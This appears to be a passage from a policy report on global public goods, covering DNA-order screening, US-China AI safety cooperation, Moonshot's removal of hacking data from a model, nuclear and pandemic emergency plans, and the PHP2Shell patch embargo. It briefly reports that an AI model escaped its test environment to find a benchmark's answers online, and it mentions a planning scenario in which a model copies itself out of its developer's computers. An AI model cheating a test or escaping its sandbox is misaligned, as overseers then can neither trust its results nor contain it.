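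By 2012 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines, according to Lugar's office. Even counting only the warheads, it cost just over $1 million for each one. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. But the money was not responsible for all of these reductions, because Russia had agreed in treaties to get rid of many of its weapons anyway.

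The effect on theft is harder to measure. In the early and mid-1990s, police seized more than a kilogram of highly enriched uranium on several occasions. Later confirmed seizures were much smaller. Better security and the recovery of the Russian economy probably both contributed. Nobody can count undetected thefts, however.

The best evidence on people comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber, published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western research grants were less willing to do so, but the grants were not assigned at random, so their recipients may already have differed from other scientists.

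In this case, the recipient had to reveal most of the secrets, because American engineers needed to know what they were protecting. Russia kept the engineers out of some sites, and progress often depended on scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories, who had started working together directly. This agrees with Ding's argument about trust between experts.

American critics worried that aid for dismantling old missiles would free Russian money for new ones. They had a point, but Russia was struggling to pay its soldiers in the 1990s and probably would not have spent as much on security by itself. Fences and detectors also could not be used to improve missiles.

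The American lead did not stop other countries from contributing, though they joined more than ten years later. In 2002 the G8, a group of large economies, promised up to $20 billion over ten years for this kind of work, mostly in the former Soviet Union, with the United States to provide half.

Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American nuclear power stations. Taxpayers had to cover little of the cost because the buyers needed fuel anyway.

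Russia ended most of the cooperation at the end of 2014, after relations broke down over Ukraine. The fences remained, but Russia now had to pay for the guards and repairs, and the United States could no longer check whether it did. Paying for the weakest link therefore works best if the recipient can take over the running costs before a political dispute ends the cooperation.

### Screening DNA orders

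Before filling an order, companies that make DNA for biologists can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that concern about misuse grew after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and that private organisations developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s.

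Screening protects everyone who might catch a disease, but the supplier pays for the software and the staff who review suspicious orders, and has to accept delays. Competition also discourages screening. Suppose two suppliers each fill 10,000 orders a year at a profit of 20 dollars each, and screening costs 2 dollars per order. If only one of them screens and keeps its prices the same, its profit falls from 200,000 dollars to 180,000. If it raises its prices by 2 dollars and loses a tenth of its customers, its profit is also 180,000. If both have to screen, both can raise their prices, and customers have little reason to switch.

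This is why a careful supplier may want the government to regulate it. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, November 2026). GEN's *Open Letter* made a similar demand in June 2026 on behalf of scientists, security experts and former White House officials.

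The United States has so far relied on its power as a customer. The framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, and the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The replacement takes full effect in October 2027.

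Under the new policy, federally funded scientists can buy synthetic DNA, and laboratory machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and report suspicious orders. NIST will now test suppliers, who vouched for themselves under the older framework. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

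Certification gives suppliers a reason to screen because it is excludable. A supplier that doesn't screen still benefits from the lower risk of a pandemic, but it can't sell to federally funded laboratories. In the example, if a quarter of each supplier's orders came from these laboratories, a supplier that refused to screen would lose 50,000 dollars in profit and save at most 20,000.

The policy does little to change the incentives of a supplier that sells only to private customers. A future president could also revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening. H.R. 10197 was introduced on 31 August 2026 and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Unless Congress passes them by early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress,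 where NTI hopes to see a combined bill.

In October 2024, Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers on screening DNA orders. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, places risky biotechnology under state supervision but doesn't itself explicitly require suppliers to screen orders. Some suppliers with large operations in China screen voluntarily as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol.

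Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on market access could spread screening worldwide without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This form of leadership places little burden on a country with a large market. It has less effect on suppliers with no American customers, who may most need encouragement.

Hopkins also recommends aligning American rules with the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which in 2024 published one for screening synthetic genes. A common standard spares suppliers from meeting different rules in every country, and it gives governments with little expertise something to copy. But agreeing on a standard doesn't make suppliers follow it. A shipowner whose oil tankers meet the common standard gains access to ports, while a DNA supplier gains nothing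 similar unless its customers or its government insist on the standard.

Cheaper screening would also help. Non-profit organisations already offer free screening software, a best-effort safeguard, but a small supplier still has to pay someone to deal with the orders it flags.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

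A target of 80 percent would be too low under a strict weakest-link rule. It makes more sense alongside another target, that criminals shouldn't be able to tell which suppliers are careless, because every attempt then carries a risk of discovery. The drawback is that governments and campaigners can't publicly shame careless suppliers as they might shame polluting companies.

### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

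Bucknall and colleagues examined four risks of cooperation between rivals on AI safety research, with the United States and China as their main example. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

The first two risks belong to C and the third to S. The fourth is the worry Pakistan had about American locks. None of them corresponds to B, although a government with better safety methods might become more willing to deploy powerful AI. For this reason, small safety improvements could raise the overall danger in the race model by Stafford and colleagues.

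The study compares four areas of research and finds the first two in the table easier for rivals than the last two.

| Area | Example | What favours cooperation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Checking a claim rarely makes the model more capable | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
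| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The partners write down what they already know | A country may use the process to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | The partners can see how others use it | The same computers can train dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Measuring a model doesn't directly improve it | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to make a model perform better |

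The ranking is only a rough guide, because the risks vary widely within each area. Two governments could test models for false or biased answers without revealing anything about their defences. Verification can be sensitive if it requires detailed knowledge of another country's chips. Judging a particular project is probably more useful than asking whether "evaluations" as a whole are safe to share.

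Rivals can also reduce the risks by limiting what their partners see. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it, so that someone is more likely to find a back door.

Their study doesn't estimate the benefits of cooperation, so it covers only the right side of the inequality. An easy project may bring little benefit. For example, agreeing on what counts as an AI incident exposes few secrets, but it prevents no accidents until developers start to report incidents and learn from them. A joint test for dangerous behaviour might be worth more despite the higher risk.

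American and Chinese AI safety researchers cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, American researchers in the field have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. The two governments did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is more optimistic about sharing. Bengio and colleagues argue that competitors could share much of their safety research, except for sensitive intellectual property, at little or no cost. They also point out that worries about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents. Better safety methods could therefore enlarge the market for all developers, which gives companies a commercial reason to share them.

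Rivals could share several of the Consensus's priorities quite easily, such as filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, common reporting of serious cyber incidents, and DNA screening. Others are harder to share. For example, Bengio and colleagues want tougher tests of AI's hacking abilities, but these are among the evaluations most likely to involve national secrets. The experts agree that the research is important, but their governments might still not let them exchange the results.

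### Moonshot removes hacking material

Filtering training data is especially useful for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model, and users can remove many of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. They estimate that the best open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

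In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported that this was the company's most capable open-weight model. Moonshot tested how well models could exploit real software flaws. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent.

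A less capable product puts Moonshot at a disadvantage, for example when security companies want a model that can test their own systems. The benefit goes to anyone a criminal might otherwise have used the model to attack. Most of those people are not Moonshot's customers, and many live outside China.

Moonshot may not have given up very much. K3.1 Pro remained competitive at ordinary programming, scoring 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Moonshot also had its own reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned American chips, and in August its previous model, Kimi K3, had escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

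The benefit was limited too. The released model is far better at hacking than K3, which solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A criminal who wants a more capable model can choose V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which solved 85.7 percent. Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but they lowered the highest score among these open-weight models by only 4.8 points.

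Moonshot's restraint would have had more effect if DeepSeek had made similar cuts, but each company may win customers if the other makes cuts and it doesn't. The United States can't easily impose a common limit on two Chinese companies, but China's government could, and doing so would also protect Chinese computers.

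## Joint plans for emergencies

Locks, filters and screening make accidents less likely, but some will still happen. In a joint plan, countries agree in advance how they will respond, which requires them to answer at least five questions. The 1986 convention on assistance after a nuclear accident, which countries negotiated alongside the notification treaty after Chernobyl, covers four of them.

| Question | Answer in the nuclear assistance convention |
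|---|---|
| Who calls whom? | The country in trouble asks other members directly or through the IAEA, and every member names a contact who is always available |
| What must it disclose? | What kind of help it needs, and whatever others have to know to decide if they can provide it |
| Who sends help? | Nobody has to, but a country that gets a request must promptly say whether it can help |
| Who pays? | The country that asked, unless the helper offers its services free |
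| Who gets scarce supplies? | No rule |

Under the convention, a country that receives help normally can't sue the helpers for damage they cause, and it has to handle claims from anyone else. Members can opt out of this rule. A similar question about liability held up an American-Russian plan for years.

### Why governments put off planning

Suppose a country could run an international emergency team for 30 million dollars a year. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of an emergency in which the team would save that country and 49 others 1 billion dollars each. The expected saving is 1 billion dollars a year for the 50 countries together but only 20 million for the country that pays, so it doesn't set up the team.

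Political incentives make this worse. A minister in office for four years has only about an 8 percent chance of needing the team, but will certainly have to defend spending 120 million dollars on it.

Plans for sharing scarce supplies are also weak because governments are most tempted to break their promises during an emergency. In September 2009 the United States promised to donate a tenth of its swine flu vaccine to other countries. Production then fell behind, and in October the government said that Americans at high risk would come first. Australia wanted the manufacturer CSL to supply Australians before it exported doses to the United States. In 2021 India halted most vaccine exports during its worst wave of COVID-19, although COVAX, the programme buying doses for poorer countries, was relying on an Indian manufacturer.

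Governments also have less reason to prepare if they expect others to break their promises. If the country in the example thinks the plan has a 40 percent chance of working as agreed, its expected saving drops from 20 million dollars a year to 8 million. Governments can reduce the problem by delivering supplies before an emergency, or by spreading production over several countries so that no single export ban cuts off the whole supply.

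### American and Russian officers in Colorado

Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have read the year 2000 as 1900. The American and Russian governments worried that a faulty radar or satellite might then report an attack that wasn't happening, leaving leaders only 6 to 10 minutes to decide whether to retaliate. They did not expect the date error to launch missiles.

Something similar had happened in January 1995, when Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the crews.

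The United States and Russia agreed to watch for launches together from an air force base in Colorado Springs. The plan had existed since the previous winter, but Russia put off joining because of the war in Kosovo, according to Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999).

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes how the centre worked. Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. If American sensors detected a launch of 500 kilometres or more, the crew would see seven facts about it, including when and where the missiles took off, how many there were and where they would land. The officers would discuss these and tell Moscow over a dedicated telephone line.

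The centre cost 4.5 million dollars. The Washington Times (1999) reported that the Pentagon spent another 10 million on Russian weapons computers and 3.6 billion on preparing its own systems, so the centre added only about an eighth of a percent to the cost.

Nineteen Russian officers took part over the New Year, and nobody detected any unexpected launches, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The crews saw three short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya, but these flew less than 500 kilometres. The two militaries showed at the centre that they could run a common procedure when relations were bad. They never had to correct a false alarm there, so nobody knows whether they could have.

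Trust was in doubt because the Russian officers saw processed American data, not the raw signals, and Russia supplied no electronic data of its own. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer at the Brookings Institution, called the centre "just a Band-Aid" for the decay of Russia's own systems. It was also unclear whether Moscow would trust data from an American base over data from its own radar.

Suppose a Russian radar reports an attack, Moscow thinks there is a chance p that the attack is real, and Colorado reports no launch. If there is no attack, Colorado always says so. If there is one, the Americans manage to hide it with probability h. The chance that the attack is real is then

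p × h / (p × h + 1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, the message from Colorado lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.6 percent when h is 5 percent, but only to 9.5 percent when h is 95 percent. A reassuring message is weak evidence if an attacker could easily send the same one. Raw data would have been harder to fake, but it would also have revealed more about American satellites.

### The centre in Moscow that was never built

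In June 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Both would supply data from their warning systems, and they hoped eventually to include other countries. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) put the cost at $7 million and the opening date at June 2001.

The project soon stalled over whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on its equipment and accept liability for damage during construction. American officials worried about setting a precedent for other projects, Fox News reported. In 2007, Russian officials added a political condition, telling Arms Control Today that Russia would not want to reveal details of its warning system if the United States placed missile interceptors in Poland (*U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*).

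American and Russian lawyers were still negotiating terms for a Joint Data Exchange Center in 2008, and the centre was never built. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes the American delegation giving examples of what could go wrong, such as a drunken visitor destroying computers or an accident in the car park. By the end of the day, the Russian experts had provisionally accepted that the two governments wouldn't sue each other, but the issue of American contractors was still unresolved.

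The project failed because of a dispute over legal terms that might have affected other agreements, and later because of a loss of trust. Free-riding doesn't explain the failure, since there were only two parties, both said they wanted the centre, and 7 million dollars was trivial next to either country's military budget. The largest country was also willing to lead.

The centre might not have helped much anyway. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that exchanging data could even cause an accident. If one side's system detects an attack and the other side reports nothing, officers in a crisis may suspect a trick. Podvig also thought Russian officers' low confidence in their own warning system was partly a good thing, because it made them less likely to act on a false alarm.

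He proposed that each country keep its missiles off alert most of the time without letting the other see when. Neither could safely plan a surprise attack, and a missile that isn't ready can't be launched by mistake. This needs no treaty, inspectors or shared building, so one country could do it alone and make both safer. But its government would have to accept a slower response to a real attack, and nobody abroad could check that it had kept its missiles off alert.

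### Better hotlines

A hotline is a simpler plan that settles only who calls whom. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had been slow to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Technicians later checked it for year 2000 computer faults and added backup telephone links.

A more recent proposal, CATALINK, would supplement existing hotlines by connecting the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and perhaps others. *Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, 2020) describes a simple device that could send messages over a separate network even if the internet, mobile phones and electricity failed. The designs would be public and use as few parts as possible, so that each government could check them for back doors, such as the hidden switches Pakistan feared were in American nuclear locks.

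Hotline technology resembles a best-effort safeguard, because one group can develop it for everybody. Using it is a weakest-link problem, because a call needs both sides to take part. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers. China refused, and a more reliable device would not have changed that.

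### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Influenza changes constantly, so laboratories need fresh samples to see whether a strain is becoming more dangerous and whether vaccines still match it. For decades, countries sent samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which passed viruses on to vaccine manufacturers for free.

Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu around the start of 2007. More people had died from the virus there than in any other country, and its government had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was giving away viruses that companies could use to make vaccines it might be unable to afford, or to buy at all in a pandemic.

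The refusal endangered Indonesians as well as everyone else, because foreign laboratories could no longer follow how the virus was changing. But it was an effective threat, because a country is the only supplier of a strain that circulates nowhere else. Once the strain spreads, other infected countries can supply samples, and the first country loses most of its bargaining power. A country that wants something in return for its samples therefore has to agree on the terms before a pandemic, or withhold samples when doing so is most dangerous.

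WHO members agreed on terms in the 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of potentially pandemic influenza with the network, and a manufacturer that wants them signs a contract with the WHO. A vaccine manufacturer must choose two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10 percent for the WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also together pay about 28 million dollars a year, roughly half of what the network cost to run in 2010.

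This is a much better arrangement than asking for donations once a pandemic has begun, but no influenza pandemic has tested it yet. It also covers only influenza, so it gave nobody a claim to COVID-19 vaccines.

### Vaccines in return for pathogens

The WHO Pandemic Agreement extends the bargain to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions.

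Countries would quickly share pathogens that could cause a pandemic, along with their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO as it produces them. It would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and the WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. A company producing 100 million doses a month would therefore donate at least 10 million and reserve up to 10 million more for the WHO to buy. The WHO would distribute the vaccines, medicines and tests according to risk and need.

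This turns part of a public good into an exchange. Suppose a country loses 10 by sharing a new virus, mostly through the travel bans that may follow, and gains only 4 from better vaccines abroad. It is better off keeping the virus to itself. If sharing also brings a guaranteed supply of doses worth 8, the country gains 2 overall. Similarly, a company may find it worthwhile to give up a fifth of its production if it can start work weeks earlier. The lower risk of a pandemic remains a public good, but each side can now withhold its samples or doses from the other.

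To make the exchange work, governments have to make access to pathogens excludable, which is harder than it used to be. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, without a sample from China. A company has less reason to sign a contract if anybody can download the sequence. But limiting downloads to companies that have signed will delay or deter some researchers who might have discovered something useful, so even a perfectly fair exchange gives up some of the benefit of a non-rival good.

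### The unfinished annex

The agreement left the details of the exchange to an annex, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. They missed that deadline, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

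*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the disputes as they stood in the autumn. The article comes from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries.

- **Which pathogens?** Negotiators largely agree on combining a list with criteria for new pathogens. Most rich countries want the definition to leave room for others, while many developing countries want a closed definition, so that they know what they are committing themselves to.
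- **How soon?** Many countries, mostly rich ones, want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying such a pathogen and to share samples on request. Others want to assess the risk first, since a new virus from a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.
- **Is sharing a legal duty?** There is no agreement yet. Some developing countries won't accept a duty until they know what they will get for it.
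- **When do the benefits begin?** Some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause a smaller international emergency, but have resisted promising vaccines and medicines before a full pandemic.

The last dispute matters most for prevention. Doses are most valuable early, when they might keep an outbreak from spreading. But under the percentages in the agreement, a country could share its virus and be guaranteed nothing until the outbreak had become a pandemic. However, manufacturers can't reserve a fifth of production for every local outbreak without making their contracts much less attractive.

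### What the American absence changes

President Trump's order to leave the WHO also pulled the United States out of the negotiations. The other members adopted the agreement four months later, so they did not need the largest country's participation to write common rules.

Other countries need the United States more to carry out the rules than to write them. Many of the companies that would supply vaccines and medicines are American. They can sign contracts with the WHO without their government's approval, and access to pathogens gives them a reason to. But in an emergency the US government could order them to supply Americans first, and as a non-member it would not be legally bound by the agreement to do otherwise. The broken promises of 2009 and 2021 suggest that even membership would give only partial protection.

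The United States can also get samples in other ways. It reportedly requested them in connection with aid in drafts of its recent health agreements with African governments. If many countries accept such terms, American companies could get viruses without joining the WHO system, and other companies might ask why they should give away a tenth of their production. Excluding companies that don't contribute only works while they have no other source of samples.

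### Planning for an AI emergency

No international agreement appears to set out what governments and companies should do in an AI emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on prevention. A policy may commit a company to stop releasing a model once it passes a danger threshold, but not set out how it would work with cloud providers, hospitals or governments if a model had already caused harm.

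Mengesha's explanation resembles the emergency team example, except that the burden falls on those who slow down their work or pay for standby capacity. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because a written plan limits what they can do later and gives regulators something to hold them to.

Mengesha compares AI with three fields that have some means of coordinating. The health regulations set deadlines for passing on a warning. The IAEA has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident. In the United States, each critical industry has a federal agency responsible for bringing its companies together. Mengesha acknowledges that the comparison has limits. These fields built trust over decades, often after disasters, and a reactor accident is usually easier to recognise than the point at which an AI agent's strange behaviour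 becomes an emergency.

The paper proposes a registry of response plans:

1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers.
2. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps. Two companies might each be counting on the same cloud provider, for instance, or everyone might expect somebody else to warn the public.
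4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Participants could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Good plans might also count in a company's favour when it applies for government contracts or public computing power. Like the certification of DNA suppliers, these incentives give a private benefit to those who contribute to a public good.

The registry could help with assurance problems but would do less about a party that prefers to free-ride. A bond depends on an authority that can collect it, and Mengesha doesn't say which authority could collect one from both an American company and a Chinese one. Detailed plans could also help an attacker, so the paper proposes restricting access to them.

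Governments could keep a list of emergency contacts, like the one in the nuclear convention, without setting up a registry. Such a list might have kept OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach from sitting unread. It would cost very little, and governments could test it by calling the contacts.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 companies and governments had to improvise a worldwide response to PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that more than 70 percent of websites use. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use them to run programs on somebody else's server without a password.

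The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the more serious flaw back to 2024. A German government agency had paid for an outside audit, and a developer fixing one of the audit's findings noticed signs of a deeper problem. The volunteers and staff responsible for security considered several repairs, but each had drawbacks. Work stalled repeatedly because they decided by consensus, didn't know of a working attack, and had few people with the necessary knowledge. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

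On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair took 71 days. The foundation gave it in advance, under an embargo, to companies that distribute PHP, so that users everywhere could install it as soon as the flaws became public on 22 October.

The news leaked two days before that date. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user who spread it later said they had not known about the restrictions. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and that early on 21 October the software company Chainguard released the fix to its customers. Anyone could now study the fix to work out the attack. The foundation published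 its patches later that day, a day ahead of schedule.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified acting before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, but this doesn't show that any attack succeeded. Acting early also protected Chainguard's customers while putting everyone still waiting at greater risk. A better plan would have specified who could end the embargo early and on what evidence.

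Telling more distributors during an embargo protects more users on the day of release but makes an early leak more likely. If each organisation that knows has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, information shared with ten organisations stays secret about 90 percent of the time, and information shared with fifty about 60 percent of the time.

Unlike vaccines, patches don't run out, so nobody had to decide who would get them first. Installing them was the harder part. Cisco's security researchers estimated, according to Greig, that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, partly because the PHP project no longer repairs versions older than 8.2. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution.

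SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some attacks in late October but no widespread ones. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. As with the year 2000 problem, a quiet outcome can mean either that the preparations worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared. The October repair also only partly fixed one critical flaw, which PHP patched in November along with six others, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

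No government led the response. The American cybersecurity agency told organisations to install the patches, but a non-profit foundation coordinated the repair, with help from AI companies and security firms. This effort produced a patch for the whole world but didn't settle who would pay for the next one. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to fund its security work. Each company will get the next patch whether or not it contributes.

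## Whether a group of countries can replace a leader

Nye builds on the American economist Charles Kindleberger, who blamed the length and depth of the Great Depression on the lack of a leading country. Critics replied that several countries can share a leader's work. This works only if each country has a reason not to leave the work to the others.

### The 1930s without a leader

Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that after 1929 a leading country should have kept its market open to goods that exporters couldn't sell elsewhere, lent more abroad when business was bad, and supplied cash to banks in a crisis. Eichengreen and DeLong quote this list in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*. Britain had played the leader's role before the First World War. By 1929, according to Kindleberger, Britain was unable to play it and the United States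 was unwilling.

The banking crisis of 1931 began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin, London and New York. Kindleberger (1988) argues in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that the main problem was that nobody could lend enough to stop it. The new Bank for International Settlements tried to arrange loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said that Britain was too weak to lend more, and the United States and France had not yet accepted any international responsibility.

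Nye used the term "Kindleberger trap" for the danger that a rising China would free-ride, as the United States had done between the world wars. Kwan argued in *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap* (2025) that the trap was becoming a reality. The United States was stepping back, while China's economy was still only 64 percent as large as America's and its currency played a much smaller role in world trade.

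The Depression is only one case, and economists disagree about its causes. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, for example, mainly blame American monetary policy. An emergency lender also needs a huge amount of money within hours, while countries can build a disease surveillance network over years from small contributions.

The euro crisis turned out differently. Eichengreen and DeLong warned in June 2012 that Europe was repeating 1931, because Germany was unwilling to lead and the European Central Bank believed it lacked the authority to rescue governments. Six weeks later the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain and Italy could soon borrow more cheaply, although the bank never bought any bonds under the programme it announced afterwards.

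An institution shared by 17 countries had done a leader's job. In 1973, Kindleberger had called international institutions with real authority the most attractive alternative to a new leader, but perhaps the least likely. Few institutions have the necessary power, though. The WHO, for example, can't create money as a central bank can, so it has to ask for it.

### Sharing the work

The theory that grew out of Kindleberger's work assumes that the leader supplies a public good and that the other countries can't organise to supply it. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, questioned both assumptions and showed that the decline of a dominant power can leave countries better off.

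A group of countries with no dominant member might replace a leader if it is a sufficient coalition, meaning that it gains from supplying a safeguard even if outsiders don't contribute. Verdier, in *Transnational Enforcement Leadership and the World Police Paradox*, imagines cybercriminals who do 10 dollars of harm to each of twenty countries. Any country could break up the gang for 40 dollars, but none would pay 40 to save 10. Five countries could form a sufficient coalition by paying 8 dollars each, since each would gain 2 dollars even if the other fifteen paid nothing.

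The decline of a leader can help or hurt, depending on whether the others cooperate. In the warning fund, one country has a stake of 40 and twelve have 5 each. Suppose the same total of 100 were instead split equally among four countries, giving each a stake of 25. They would supply 100 if they acted together, but only 25 if they acted separately, which is less than the single leader's 40.

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* argues that the G7, a group of seven large economies, took over from the United States as the stabiliser of the world economy. But because the United States is the G7's largest member, the example is better evidence that a group can share the work with a leader than that it can do without one. The political scientist Joanne Gowa thought that critics of hegemonic stability theory overstated their case, because the assumptions they attacked capture real barriers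 to free trade.

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted that American dominance had helped to create the main economic institutions after the Second World War. But he argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the leadership of the country that built them. Their members have already done the work of setting them up, and they know the rules and one another's record. The WHO's survival after the American withdrawal fits this argument, although the organisation had to shrink.

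Keohane also distinguished cooperation, which requires countries to change their policies, from harmony, in which each country's self-interested policies already suit the others. Sweden's radiation monitors revealed the Chernobyl accident, but Sweden had installed them to protect its own workers, so the case is closer to harmony. It is therefore weak evidence that countries will make sacrifices for one another without a leader.

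Durable institutions can also preserve outdated rules. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) uses nuclear power and synthetic biology to argue that countries struggle to agree on strong rules while a technology is new. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then industries and governments have adapted to the existing rules and have less reason to change them.

### Twelve small countries try it

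Suppose the large country leaves the warning fund for good and the twelve small countries agree to act as one. Their combined stake is 60, so they pay 5 each and supply 60, which is 50% more than the leader's 40. Eight of them would be enough to match the leader.

The table shows the results for groups of different sizes. Gains are after payments. The first row, the case without an agreement, assumes that the twelve countries split the cost of the 5 units they supply.

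| Countries in the group | Total supplied | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 7.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 | 40 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| 11 | 55 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 12 | 60 | 15.5 | – |

All twelve countries prefer the full group to no agreement. But each gets 15.5 by staying and 20.0 by leaving while the other eleven stay, so countries start to leave. Even the full group doesn't make up for losing the leader, since each small country gained 18.4 when the large one paid for everything.

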